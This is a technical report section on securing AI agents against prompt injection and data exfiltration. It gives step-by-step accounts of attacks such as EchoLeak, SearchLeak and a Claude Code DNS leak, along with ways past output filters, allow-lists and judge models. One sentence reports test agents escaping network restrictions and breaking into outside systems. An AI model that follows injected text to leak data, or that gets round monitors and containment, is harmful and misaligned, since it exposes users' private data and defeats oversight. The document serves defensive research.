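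Data-loss filters search outgoing content for fixed patterns such as card numbers, labels such as "confidential", or passages from registered documents. They are good at catching an employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet. But a language model can rewrite data on request, and the new version may not match anything the filter looks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which injected text made Copilot encode private data in invisible characters and put them in a harmless-looking link.

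### EchoLeak, from incoming e-mail to outgoing request

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a more serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the company's account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the defences that failed. Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chats. Although outsiders could not query it and it could not send e-mail on its own, an attacker needed only an employee's e-mail address to exploit the flaw.

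1. The attacker e-mails the employee. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets the message through, because it reads like a request to the employee and never mentions AI.
2. The message sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot something. It is long and covers many office topics, so when the retrieval software splits it into passages, one of them is likely to match the question.
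3. Copilot's model receives that passage together with the employee's internal data. It follows the attacker's text, picks out the most sensitive information in its context window and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot's output filter, which should remove outside links, misses this one because it uses a less common notation.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. The Copilot page has a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server is not on the list.
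6. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and that fetches other web addresses on request. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the requested address with the data in it.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker also instructed Copilot never to mention the e-mail, so the answer would not have cited it as a source.

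A firewall at the employee's company would have detected only a routine encrypted connection from a browser to Microsoft, because the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's service. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. A sandbox around Copilot would not have helped either, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the employee's browser sent the request to Microsoft.

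The content security policy worked as written. The version Ravia published has about 30 entries, 11 of which admit every host under a domain, and the attack needed only one service on any of those hosts that would forward a request. The team first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, so they kept looking and found the one in Teams.

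Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the vulnerability's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. These options would exclude the attacker's text entirely, but also any useful information outsiders had sent.

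Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection used for actual data theft from a deployed product. That is somewhat overstated, since only the people who discovered the attack are known to have carried it out. On his weblog, Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### The same weakness a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time on its enterprise search. The employee had to click a genuine Microsoft link whose search terms contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and put what it found in an image address. The browser requested the image while Copilot was still generating its answer, before Microsoft's output filter had run. Bing's image search, which fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, then passed the data to the attacker.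 Bing was already on the list Ravia published the year before.

As The Next Web points out, a conventional filter based on site reputation would allow a link to Microsoft, and a content security policy that permits Bing would allow the image request. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, although its numerical score is only 6.5, and records that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and nobody had exploited it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists another Copilot leak, which Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August.

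Varonis advises companies to treat any allow-listed site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way out for data. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because few customers know every function of every service on their lists. Microsoft twice overlooked this kind of fetching function among its own services.

### Claude Code and name lookups

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. It asks for approval before running many of them, but early versions ran a built-in list of "safe" commands without asking. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use this list to steal secrets. Text injected into a code file made the agent read a key from a local file and then run a network-testing command from the list, with the key included in the name of the computer to test.

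The command leaked the key before it connected to anything. A computer finds a name's numerical address by sending the name to a resolver, which the company or its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver does not know the answer, it asks a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore receive the whole name, including any text in front of the domain. A firewall that blocks every outside web server does not prevent this if lookups still work. Limits on the volume of outgoing data do not prevent it either, because a name can have up to 253 characters and many keys are shorter.

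Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands in versions before 1.0.4 and notes that users with automatic updates have already received the fix. According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic removed the testing and lookup commands from the list. The agent now has to ask before it runs one, which helps if the developer notices an odd name in the request. A DNS filter that resolved only names under approved domains would have stopped the leak even if the developer had allowed the command.

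### What the agent sends, and to whose account

An allow-list of destinations controls which machines an agent can contact, but not what the agent sends them or who ultimately receives it. The accounts-payable agent has to reach the company's mail server, which delivers to any email address. The connection through the firewall is the same whether the statement of balances goes to the supplier or to the outsider.

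Shared services create the same problem because attackers can open accounts on them too. Before version 2.1.163, Claude Code had another flaw of this kind. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's tool for fetching web pages had pre-approved the entire domain of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The tool therefore fetched pages there without asking the user, even if an attacker had published them.

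Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, conclude that agents need filtering by application as well as by network address. Such a filter would restrict, for example, which programming interfaces an add-on may call or which accounts it may contact in a messaging app. They add that the same restrictions must cover web browsing, e-mail, messaging and shell commands, because an attacker blocked on one channel will use another.

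A filter of this kind has to read the request itself, so it must either decrypt the traffic or run inside the tool. For the accounts-payable agent, the easiest place to put the filter is the mail tool, where ordinary code could refuse any recipient who is neither on the treasury desk nor in the supplier records. This would have stopped the agent from sending the statement of balances to the outsider. It would not stop the agent from sending one supplier's balances to another supplier. Preventing that requires narrow permissions on the ledger. The filter also would not stop the false payment instruction, because treasury is the right recipient for payment instructions.

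### What sandboxes and default-deny rules stop

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, credentials and network connections that someone has explicitly allowed. Default-deny outbound rules block every outgoing connection except those on a list. Both limit the damage even if an attacker controls every word the model produces, because the agent can't read a file outside its sandbox or connect directly to a server that is not on the list.

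This protection also covers causes other than prompt injection, such as model errors and malicious add-ons. A February 2026 report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw (cited in Pirch et al.). If such a skill tries to upload the user's files to its author's server, a default-deny rule blocks the upload even if the skill has not been identified as malicious.

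Developers have adopted these controls unevenly. Pirch and colleagues compared four popular open-source agents and found that only NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs a whole agent inside a sandbox, fully implemented both sandboxing and network filtering. IronClaw, which was designed with security in mind, partially implemented both. It sandboxes tools the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. OpenClaw and the minimalist Nanobot had partial sandboxing and no network filtering.

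*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that explicit rules also have the advantage of being safe to tighten. If a company removes a destination from its allow-list and changes nothing else, everything the list blocked before stays blocked. Retraining a model offers no similar guarantee, because it may make the model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another.

However, this depends on complete mediation, the rule that a reference monitor must check every request. The paper allows the monitor to consist of several parts, such as outbound proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action. In July 2026, a shared service made the network restrictions on agents that OpenAI was testing ineffective, and the agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face. The paper argues that shared services and indirect paths belong inside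 the security boundary, and it does not conclude from failures like this that containment is hopeless. It acknowledges that such a boundary is difficult to build, particularly around large, general-purpose services.

For the accounts-payable agent, complete mediation would require at least the following:

- Name lookups go through a filter that accepts only approved domains.
- No approved destination forwards requests to addresses that the caller supplies, or stores data where outsiders can read it.
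- Helper programs and outside tool servers follow the same rules as the agent.
- The agent's answers cannot make a clerk's browser load anything from an outside site.
- The agent cannot edit the rules or install a tool that avoids them.

The company could probably meet most of these conditions, since the agent needs to reach only the ledger, the knowledge base, the mail server, the model and a few carriers' sites. The exception is the mail server, which is meant to forward messages, so the company would have to rely on the recipient check there. An agent that researches new suppliers on the open web is much harder to contain, because nobody can list all the safe sites in advance.

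### The proposal to move agent security into the network

In August 2026, four researchers at the University of Chicago proposed the network as the natural place to control agents. Their paper, *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026), argues that defences inside an agent are unreliable because they depend on the same model that an attacker can manipulate. For decades, network engineers have connected machines they don't trust by putting checks between the machines.

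In the proposed design, each agent has a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to do outside itself, including tool calls, memory operations and messages to other agents. The sidecar allows the action, removes part of it, refuses it or refers it to a person. It gets its rules from a control plane, a central system that the agents cannot reach. By default, an agent may not send a user's data anywhere. For each task, the agent receives a few revocable permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

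The sidecar handles clear-cut cases with fixed rules, such as lists of permitted tools and request limits. But fixed rules cannot stop an agent from telling an approved recipient too much, so the sidecar sends less obvious cases to a separate "semantic engine". This engine needs information on the sensitivity of the data, the risk of the action, the agent's role, permissions and recent actions, the current task, and what the user wants. Its standard comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, medical details are appropriate in a health application but not in a message to a restaurant-booking service.

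Applied to the attacks in this section and to the invoice fraud, the design would do well in some cases and badly in others.

| Attack | What the sidecar would need to know | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of balances sent to the outsider | That the recipient is not the supplier concerned | Yes, with a simple rule |
| Key leaked through a name lookup | That the name is outside the approved domains | Yes, if lookups pass through the sidecar |
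| EchoLeak | That an image address in an answer contains internal data | Only if the sidecar also inspects answers to users |
| False payment instruction | That the supplier has not changed banks | No, because the sender, recipient, task and type of data are all correct |

The semantic engine is the weakest part of the design. Tran and colleagues criticise other defences for leaving such judgements to a model, and say they would turn the norms into checks that a machine can simply execute. Yet their control plane also distributes a list of approved models for semantic evaluation, so a model would still make at least some of the decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a language model used this way remains open to attack and that nobody can prove it will apply the intended policy. The engine also depends on context that the agent supplies. Tran and colleagues acknowledge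 that an attacker could manipulate this context to get a forbidden action approved.

The design has other acknowledged gaps. It checks what an agent sends but leaves checks on what the agent receives for later work, because a sender can hide or fake the information those checks would need. The design also can't control data once an outside service has it. It works best when the company knows its agents and workflows in advance, but agents often start sub-agents and pick up new tools as they work.

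How much of this is networking is also debatable. Tran and colleagues appeal to the end-to-end argument, a 1984 network design principle that a function belongs at the endpoints if only they can perform it completely. They reason that an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably stop its own leaks, so leak prevention belongs in the network. But the endpoint also includes the ordinary software around the model, which knows the user's request and sees each tool call before encryption. A sidecar that intercepts file access and memory operations does much the same job as that software, and a company could build it without thinking of it as a network device. The two papers agree on the important feature, which is that the check runs outside the model and the agent cannot avoid it.

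Tran and colleagues support their case with the history of network security and other teams' findings on how agents leak data. They present the architecture as a reference design to encourage research, without a prototype or measurements, so nobody yet knows how many attacks it would stop, how much it would slow an agent down, or how often it would block legitimate work. Users might switch it off if it blocked legitimate work too often. For example, if the accounts-payable agent makes five tool calls for each of 60 invoices a day, a sidecar that wrongly refuses 1% of calls will interrupt it three times a day.

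## Controls that track where text came from and check each action

The sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose is one of several designs that treat the model as untrusted and move security decisions out of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program running on an operating system, where the operating system has to stay safe whatever the program tries to do. The model may propose any action, and a reference monitor allows or blocks it.

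This premise covers more than prompt injection, because the monitor can block a forbidden request whether an outsider, a model error or a misaligned objective caused it. If the monitor blocks the request in time, security hasn't failed, even if the outsider's attack on the model fully succeeded. Training a model to resist injections still helps, because the monitor then has fewer forbidden requests to block. But security depends on the monitor, its policy and any labels it uses. An authorised user, administrator or developer has to set the policy, and nothing the agent reads may loosen it.

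### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The simplest policy, which needs no new software, is to avoid giving one agent all three parts of what Willison (2025) calls the trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. These are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this attack fails. Willison addresses people who combine tools from different makers, since no vendor can make those combinations safe. A single tool can also provide all three, as GitHub's official MCP server did when it could read public issues written by strangers, read private code and publish what it found in a pull request.

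Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this advice. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule covers damage as well as theft.

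The accounts-payable agent has all three properties under either rule. The company could remove one of them, with these results:

| What the company removes | Effect on the work | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content, by accepting e-mail only from verified suppliers | New suppliers cannot write in | Stops the lookalike domain, but not someone who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox |
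| Private data, by disconnecting the ledger and knowledge base | The agent cannot match invoices to orders | Protects the balances, but the agent can still pass on a false account number |
| Outward communication, by allowing e-mail only to treasury | Clerks have to answer suppliers themselves | Protects the balances, but the false payment instruction still reaches treasury |

The last option is the most practical. It satisfies Willison's rule, which concerns data theft, and arguably Meta's rule too. In its example of an e-mail assistant, Meta accepts sending messages only to trusted recipients as a restriction, and treasury is a trusted recipient. The company would still do better to treat a payment instruction as a change of state, which would require supervision.

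Both rules also depend on recognising untrusted content when it arrives indirectly. For example, a session that opens no e-mail can still retrieve a note the agent saved from an earlier e-mail. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and other standard principles. It also concedes that some popular uses, such as unsupervised background processes, will be hard to fit within the rule.

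### How CaMeL would process an invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but restricts how they interact. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. It would work as follows for the accounts-payable agent.

1. The software gives the planning model the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no e-mails. The model writes a program for the whole task.
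2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the mail, it labels each message with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes each message to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model extracts the order number, the amount and the account number.
4. The interpreter stores these values under names that the program can use, without showing them to the planning model. It gives them the e-mail's labels and carries the labels along whenever the program copies or combines values.
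5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, each policy is a Python function that inspects the call and its arguments and returns a decision with a reason.

In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
for mail in unread_mail():
    invoice = extract(mail, "order number, amount, account")
    order = ledger(invoice.order_number)
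    if order.amount == invoice.amount:
        email(treasury, order.supplier, invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

An e-mail that asks the agent to send the ledger to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no line that does so. But the program does copy the account number from the invoice to treasury, so the invoice fraud would succeed unless a policy stopped it. The company could require that any account number sent to treasury be labeled as coming from the supplier records. The interpreter would then refuse to send the invoice's account number, however convincing the e-mail was.

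Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of the protection comes from planning alone. They examined AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks to give 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a legitimate program, so stopping it depends on the policy.

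Planning without seeing the data causes practical difficulties. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, notes that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. Each tool's description must therefore specify its output format. AgentDojo's descriptions did not, but adding this is a modest, one-time job. Planning is harder when the data contains the task's steps. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task to read a file and follow its instructions, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose the actions.

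With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites this main result from the 2025 CaMeL paper, and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes the same two percentages.

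CaMeL's interpreter can itself have faults. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted. They also describe a subtler leak, in which a program sets a marker to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if a secret balance is low, and then sends an e-mail if the marker is still "rich". When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the marker as secret, and the e-mail reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of flaw.

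### Six designs and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend limiting what agents can do, so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns for doing this, each of which gives up some flexibility.

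| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any action off the list, and any reasoning about results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Changing course because of what it finds | Alter the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an e-mail |
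| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form answers, and comparisons between documents | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through named variables | Decisions based on what the text says | Change the value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Situations the program did not foresee | Change the values the program handles |
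| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer might need | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

The accounts-payable company could use map-reduce to sort its mail. A separate model would read each message and output only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker could write a message that is wrongly classified as an invoice, but could achieve the same by attaching an actual invoice. The pattern is less useful for the next step, in which the agent must extract an amount and an account number, because a well-formed account number can still be the wrong one.

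Developers can combine these patterns, which suit some tasks much better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied them to ten kinds of application. Three patterns suit an e-mail and calendar assistant, but only the dual-LLM pattern suits a software engineering agent, which must constantly read unfamiliar code and documentation and decide what to do next.

### How labels spread

CaMeL and similar systems use information-flow control, which means labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go or what it may influence. Anything new that a program or model produces carries all of its inputs' labels, a rule called label propagation. For example, a summary that combines an e-mail from supplier A with a ledger entry carries the labels "supplier A" and "ledger".

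Many systems simplify this to two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and write the operation that combines them as ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the company applies this rule to its original agent, which has a single context window and no separate planner.

| Step | What the model has read | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests the unread mail | The clerk's request | Trusted |
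| The software appends a supplier's e-mail | | Untrusted |
| The model requests the purchase order | The request and the e-mail | Untrusted |
| The model writes to treasury | The request, the e-mail and the purchase order | Untrusted |
| The model saves a note about the supplier | All of the above | Untrusted |
| Next morning, the model retrieves the note and requests a ledger entry | A new request and the note | Untrusted |

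After the first e-mail, the control treats everything the agent produces as untrusted, including its work the next morning. If the policy allows only trusted requests to reach treasury, it blocks every legitimate invoice along with the fraud.

The rule is deliberately conservative. The model may have ignored the e-mail when it requested the purchase order, but nobody can prove it, because any word in the context window can affect the output. In an ordinary program, a value computed from two variables inherits only the labels of those two, unless other data determined whether the computation ran. A model's output inherits every label in the context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the point at which everything has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

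Secrecy labels have a similar problem. Combining texts can shrink the group of permitted readers, much as several suppliers' e-mails shrank the agent's permissions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which A, B and C may read one text, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read anything derived from both.

Hiding untrusted text from the planner slows the spread of restrictive labels. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), puts a tool's result in a variable only if adding it to the conversation would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model without reading its contents. It can also read them, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label and the policy allows fewer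 actions.

In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of everything the model read, so passing untrusted text through it doesn't make the text trusted. SPA also labels each action according to the data that determined whether it ran. The sample program above e-mails treasury only if the invoice amount matches the order, so the outsider's invoice affects whether the message is sent. SPA therefore treats the call as influenced by untrusted data, even if the account number comes from the company's own records.

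Better system design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated networks of agents, varying their size, connections and which agents had which tools. A network's structure was strongly associated with how much usefulness it lost, with correlations of up to 0.96, but no arrangement fully prevented the loss. The simulations modelled how labels spread, so they don't show how many real office tasks would fail.

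Some researchers want to replace the pessimistic rule with an estimate of which inputs actually influenced an output, for example by removing an input and checking whether the model's action changes. This would keep many more outputs trusted, but attackers could then try to influence the model in ways the estimate misses.

### Controlled exceptions

Most useful systems therefore need exceptions. Endorsement lets the software treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification lets it release selected confidential data. For example, the accounts-payable company could have an employee call the supplier on a phone number the company already has. If the supplier confirms the new account, the software endorses that account number for payments to that supplier, but the rest of the e-mail stays untrusted.

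Endorsement can greatly reduce the number of approvals a user has to give. Kolluri and colleagues describe an e-mail that lists ten jobs, each needing a tool that only trusted requests may use. The user can approve ten separate actions or endorse the e-mail once. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, lets the agent request either. It doesn't offer declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and the researchers thought users could judge this better one action at a time. Endorsing an entire e-mail carries a similar risk, since the user vouches for all ten jobs after a single review.

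Garby and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with their own agent, Randori. Its planner can write endorsements into the program before it reads any outside data. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked Randori to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the policy blocks both this attack and the user's genuine request.

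*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and addresses what happens after a refusal. When a check blocks an action, the software searches a list of preregistered exceptions for a permitted way to continue. This keeps the agent from simply failing, but someone still has to choose the exceptions.

### Rules for each tool call

A policy engine checks each tool call against written rules and doesn't necessarily track where data came from. For the accounts-payable agent, these rules would include the mail tool's checks on recipients and account numbers. The engine can apply those checks using only the requested call and the supplier records.

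Policy engines are easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, which requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Progent, a policy engine that enforces least privilege, can run as a proxy between an unmodified agent and its tools. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in a test with GPT-4o. Task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack, and it rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack, presumably because the agent was diverted from its task less often.

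Rules that check one call at a time miss problems that develop over several calls. A limit of €10,000 per payment instruction does not stop an agent from sending five instructions for €9,000 each. *CaMeLoT* identifies this as a limitation of CaMeL's policies and proposes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

### Turning a vague request into a policy

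All of these systems enforce the policy they receive, even if it is wrong. The published results mostly avoid this problem. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that researchers wrote the policies for Progent and CaMeL with access to the benchmark's complete list of tools and data formats. The Agent-Sentry team had to write new policies by hand when it tested Progent on three agents that the released policies did not cover.

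A company can do this for a fixed process such as paying invoices. It is much harder for an agent that does whatever its user asks. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A suitable policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and deny access to everything else in the developer's GitLab session. The developer states none of these limits in the request. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then its context window contains text from the issue page. Clearing the context before setting the new permissions would be safe, but it would erase the agent's record of what it had been doing.

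*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating a user's request into a security policy as an unsolved research problem. A correct policy would allow exactly what the request allows, in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is in ordinary language and leaves its terms undefined. To apply a rule against sharing sensitive data, for example, someone has to specify which data is sensitive. Existing systems usually have a language model write the policy and do not verify the result.

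The clerk's request to process the overnight invoices is similarly incomplete. It doesn't specify whether the agent may pay a supplier whose bank has changed, accept an amount slightly above the order, or pay an invoice that has no order. A model could fill these gaps with plausible answers, most safely before it reads any invoices, but only the finance department can determine whether those answers are right.

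### A second model as judge

Instead of writing policies, developers could use a second model to check whether each action is acceptable. A model can take into account context that fixed rules miss, such as whether a payment instruction fits the clerk's request. Auto mode, which made Anthropic's browser agent highly resistant to attack, includes a classifier that checks tool calls.

However, a judging model gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule. A rule that compares an account number with the supplier's record gives the same answer however the e-mail is worded, but a judging model's answer can depend on the wording, especially if it reads the e-mail for context. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall within the remaining 1% and exploit them. As with Tran and colleagues' semantic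 engine, the model also cannot be proved correct, because no exact specification exists to compare it with.

A judging model may still catch a suspicious payment that a badly written rule allows. A sensible arrangement lets the model refuse actions that the rules permit, but never override their refusals.

### What the tests show

The drop in completed tasks varies widely between tests. The first and last rows below compare an agent without the control to one with it. The middle two come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, who kept CaMeL's separate planner and turned only its policies on or off.

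| Test | Control off | Control on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, with o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL's policies on the banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL's policies on the banking tasks, with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 79.4% | 76.3% |

The banking reruns used only 16 tasks, each run three times, so their percentages are imprecise. They also covered a different set of tasks and models from the 77% result, so they don't refute it. But they suggest that strict policies can make an agent much less useful on tasks where untrusted data legitimately affects a payment, as in the accounts-payable agent's work.

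In return, adding policies to CaMeL reduced successful attacks in the reruns from 5 of 622 completed attack runs to 0 of 588. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL and the paper's own system resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with enforcement off. These stock attacks are evidently too weak to show what enforcement adds on recent models.

Narisetty and colleagues similarly criticize researchers for testing most of these systems only against fixed sets of attacks. Detectors also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty's team therefore tested an attack tailored to Progent on an agent using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the team used one hand-written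 attack template and a weak model, and has not tried stronger automated attacks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of task completion are unfair to these systems because the unprotected agent in such tests acts without asking the user, while real products ask the user to approve consequential actions. They counted how many approvals each kind of agent would need on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

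| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Tracks labels and asks only when a call breaks the policy | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policy | 59.1% | About 17 |

On this measure, label tracking saves work. The comparison assumes that users would otherwise review every consequential action and always catch an attack, so it may overstate the first agent's security. The researchers also caution that a policy check can replace human approval only when the approval is there for security. A person may still need to review an action in case the model has misunderstood the task.

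These controls can require substantially more computation. Narisetty and colleagues, citing the CaMeL paper, report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. In a comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) reported 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL, 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT, another system-level defence.

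There is less evidence on delay. In a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia took between 5.6 and 8.5 turns per task on average, about the same as an unprotected agent. This suggests that Prudentia adds little delay, although turns measure time only roughly because some take longer than others. Prudentia also blocked every attack and needed no approvals, but the tasks were easy to protect because the agent could post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers had written.

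Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner has to account for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks without seeing the screen. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

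### Use in mainstream products

Mainstream agents mostly rely on simpler controls. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot depend on human confirmation before consequential actions. For example, Copilot's chat feature in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only tools automatically and asks before using others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and optional sandboxing. These are checks on actions, and neither account describes labels that follow data through the agent.

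Label tracking has begun to move beyond research prototypes. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form of FIDES that treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This default makes FIDES easier to adopt because unlabelled tools keep working, but a single missing label can let an attacker's text through. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled everything.

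### A protected plan with false data

A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding steps, but the data used in the planned steps may still be false. Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity, which fixes which actions run, in what order and under what conditions, from data-flow security, which protects the values those actions use. Separating the planner from untrusted text provides only control-flow integrity.

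The researchers demonstrate the gap with an attack they call branch steering. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the planner includes a branch that closes one if it appears. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The model that reads the screen mistakes the advertisement for a notice, the program takes the branch, and the click opens the attacker's site. Every step was in the approved plan. The researchers tried two defences: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. Both work only some of the time, and the researchers developed an attack against each. A policy on the click itself is hard to write, because its effect depends on what is under the pointer.

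Both successful attacks on Randori worked because the user asked for a payment based on a false document. Garby and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper places this case outside its threat model, and they regard it as a limit of information-flow control in general. The software can refuse all payments based on outside documents or allow them, but a label doesn't show whether a document is true.

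False claims do not always mislead models, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

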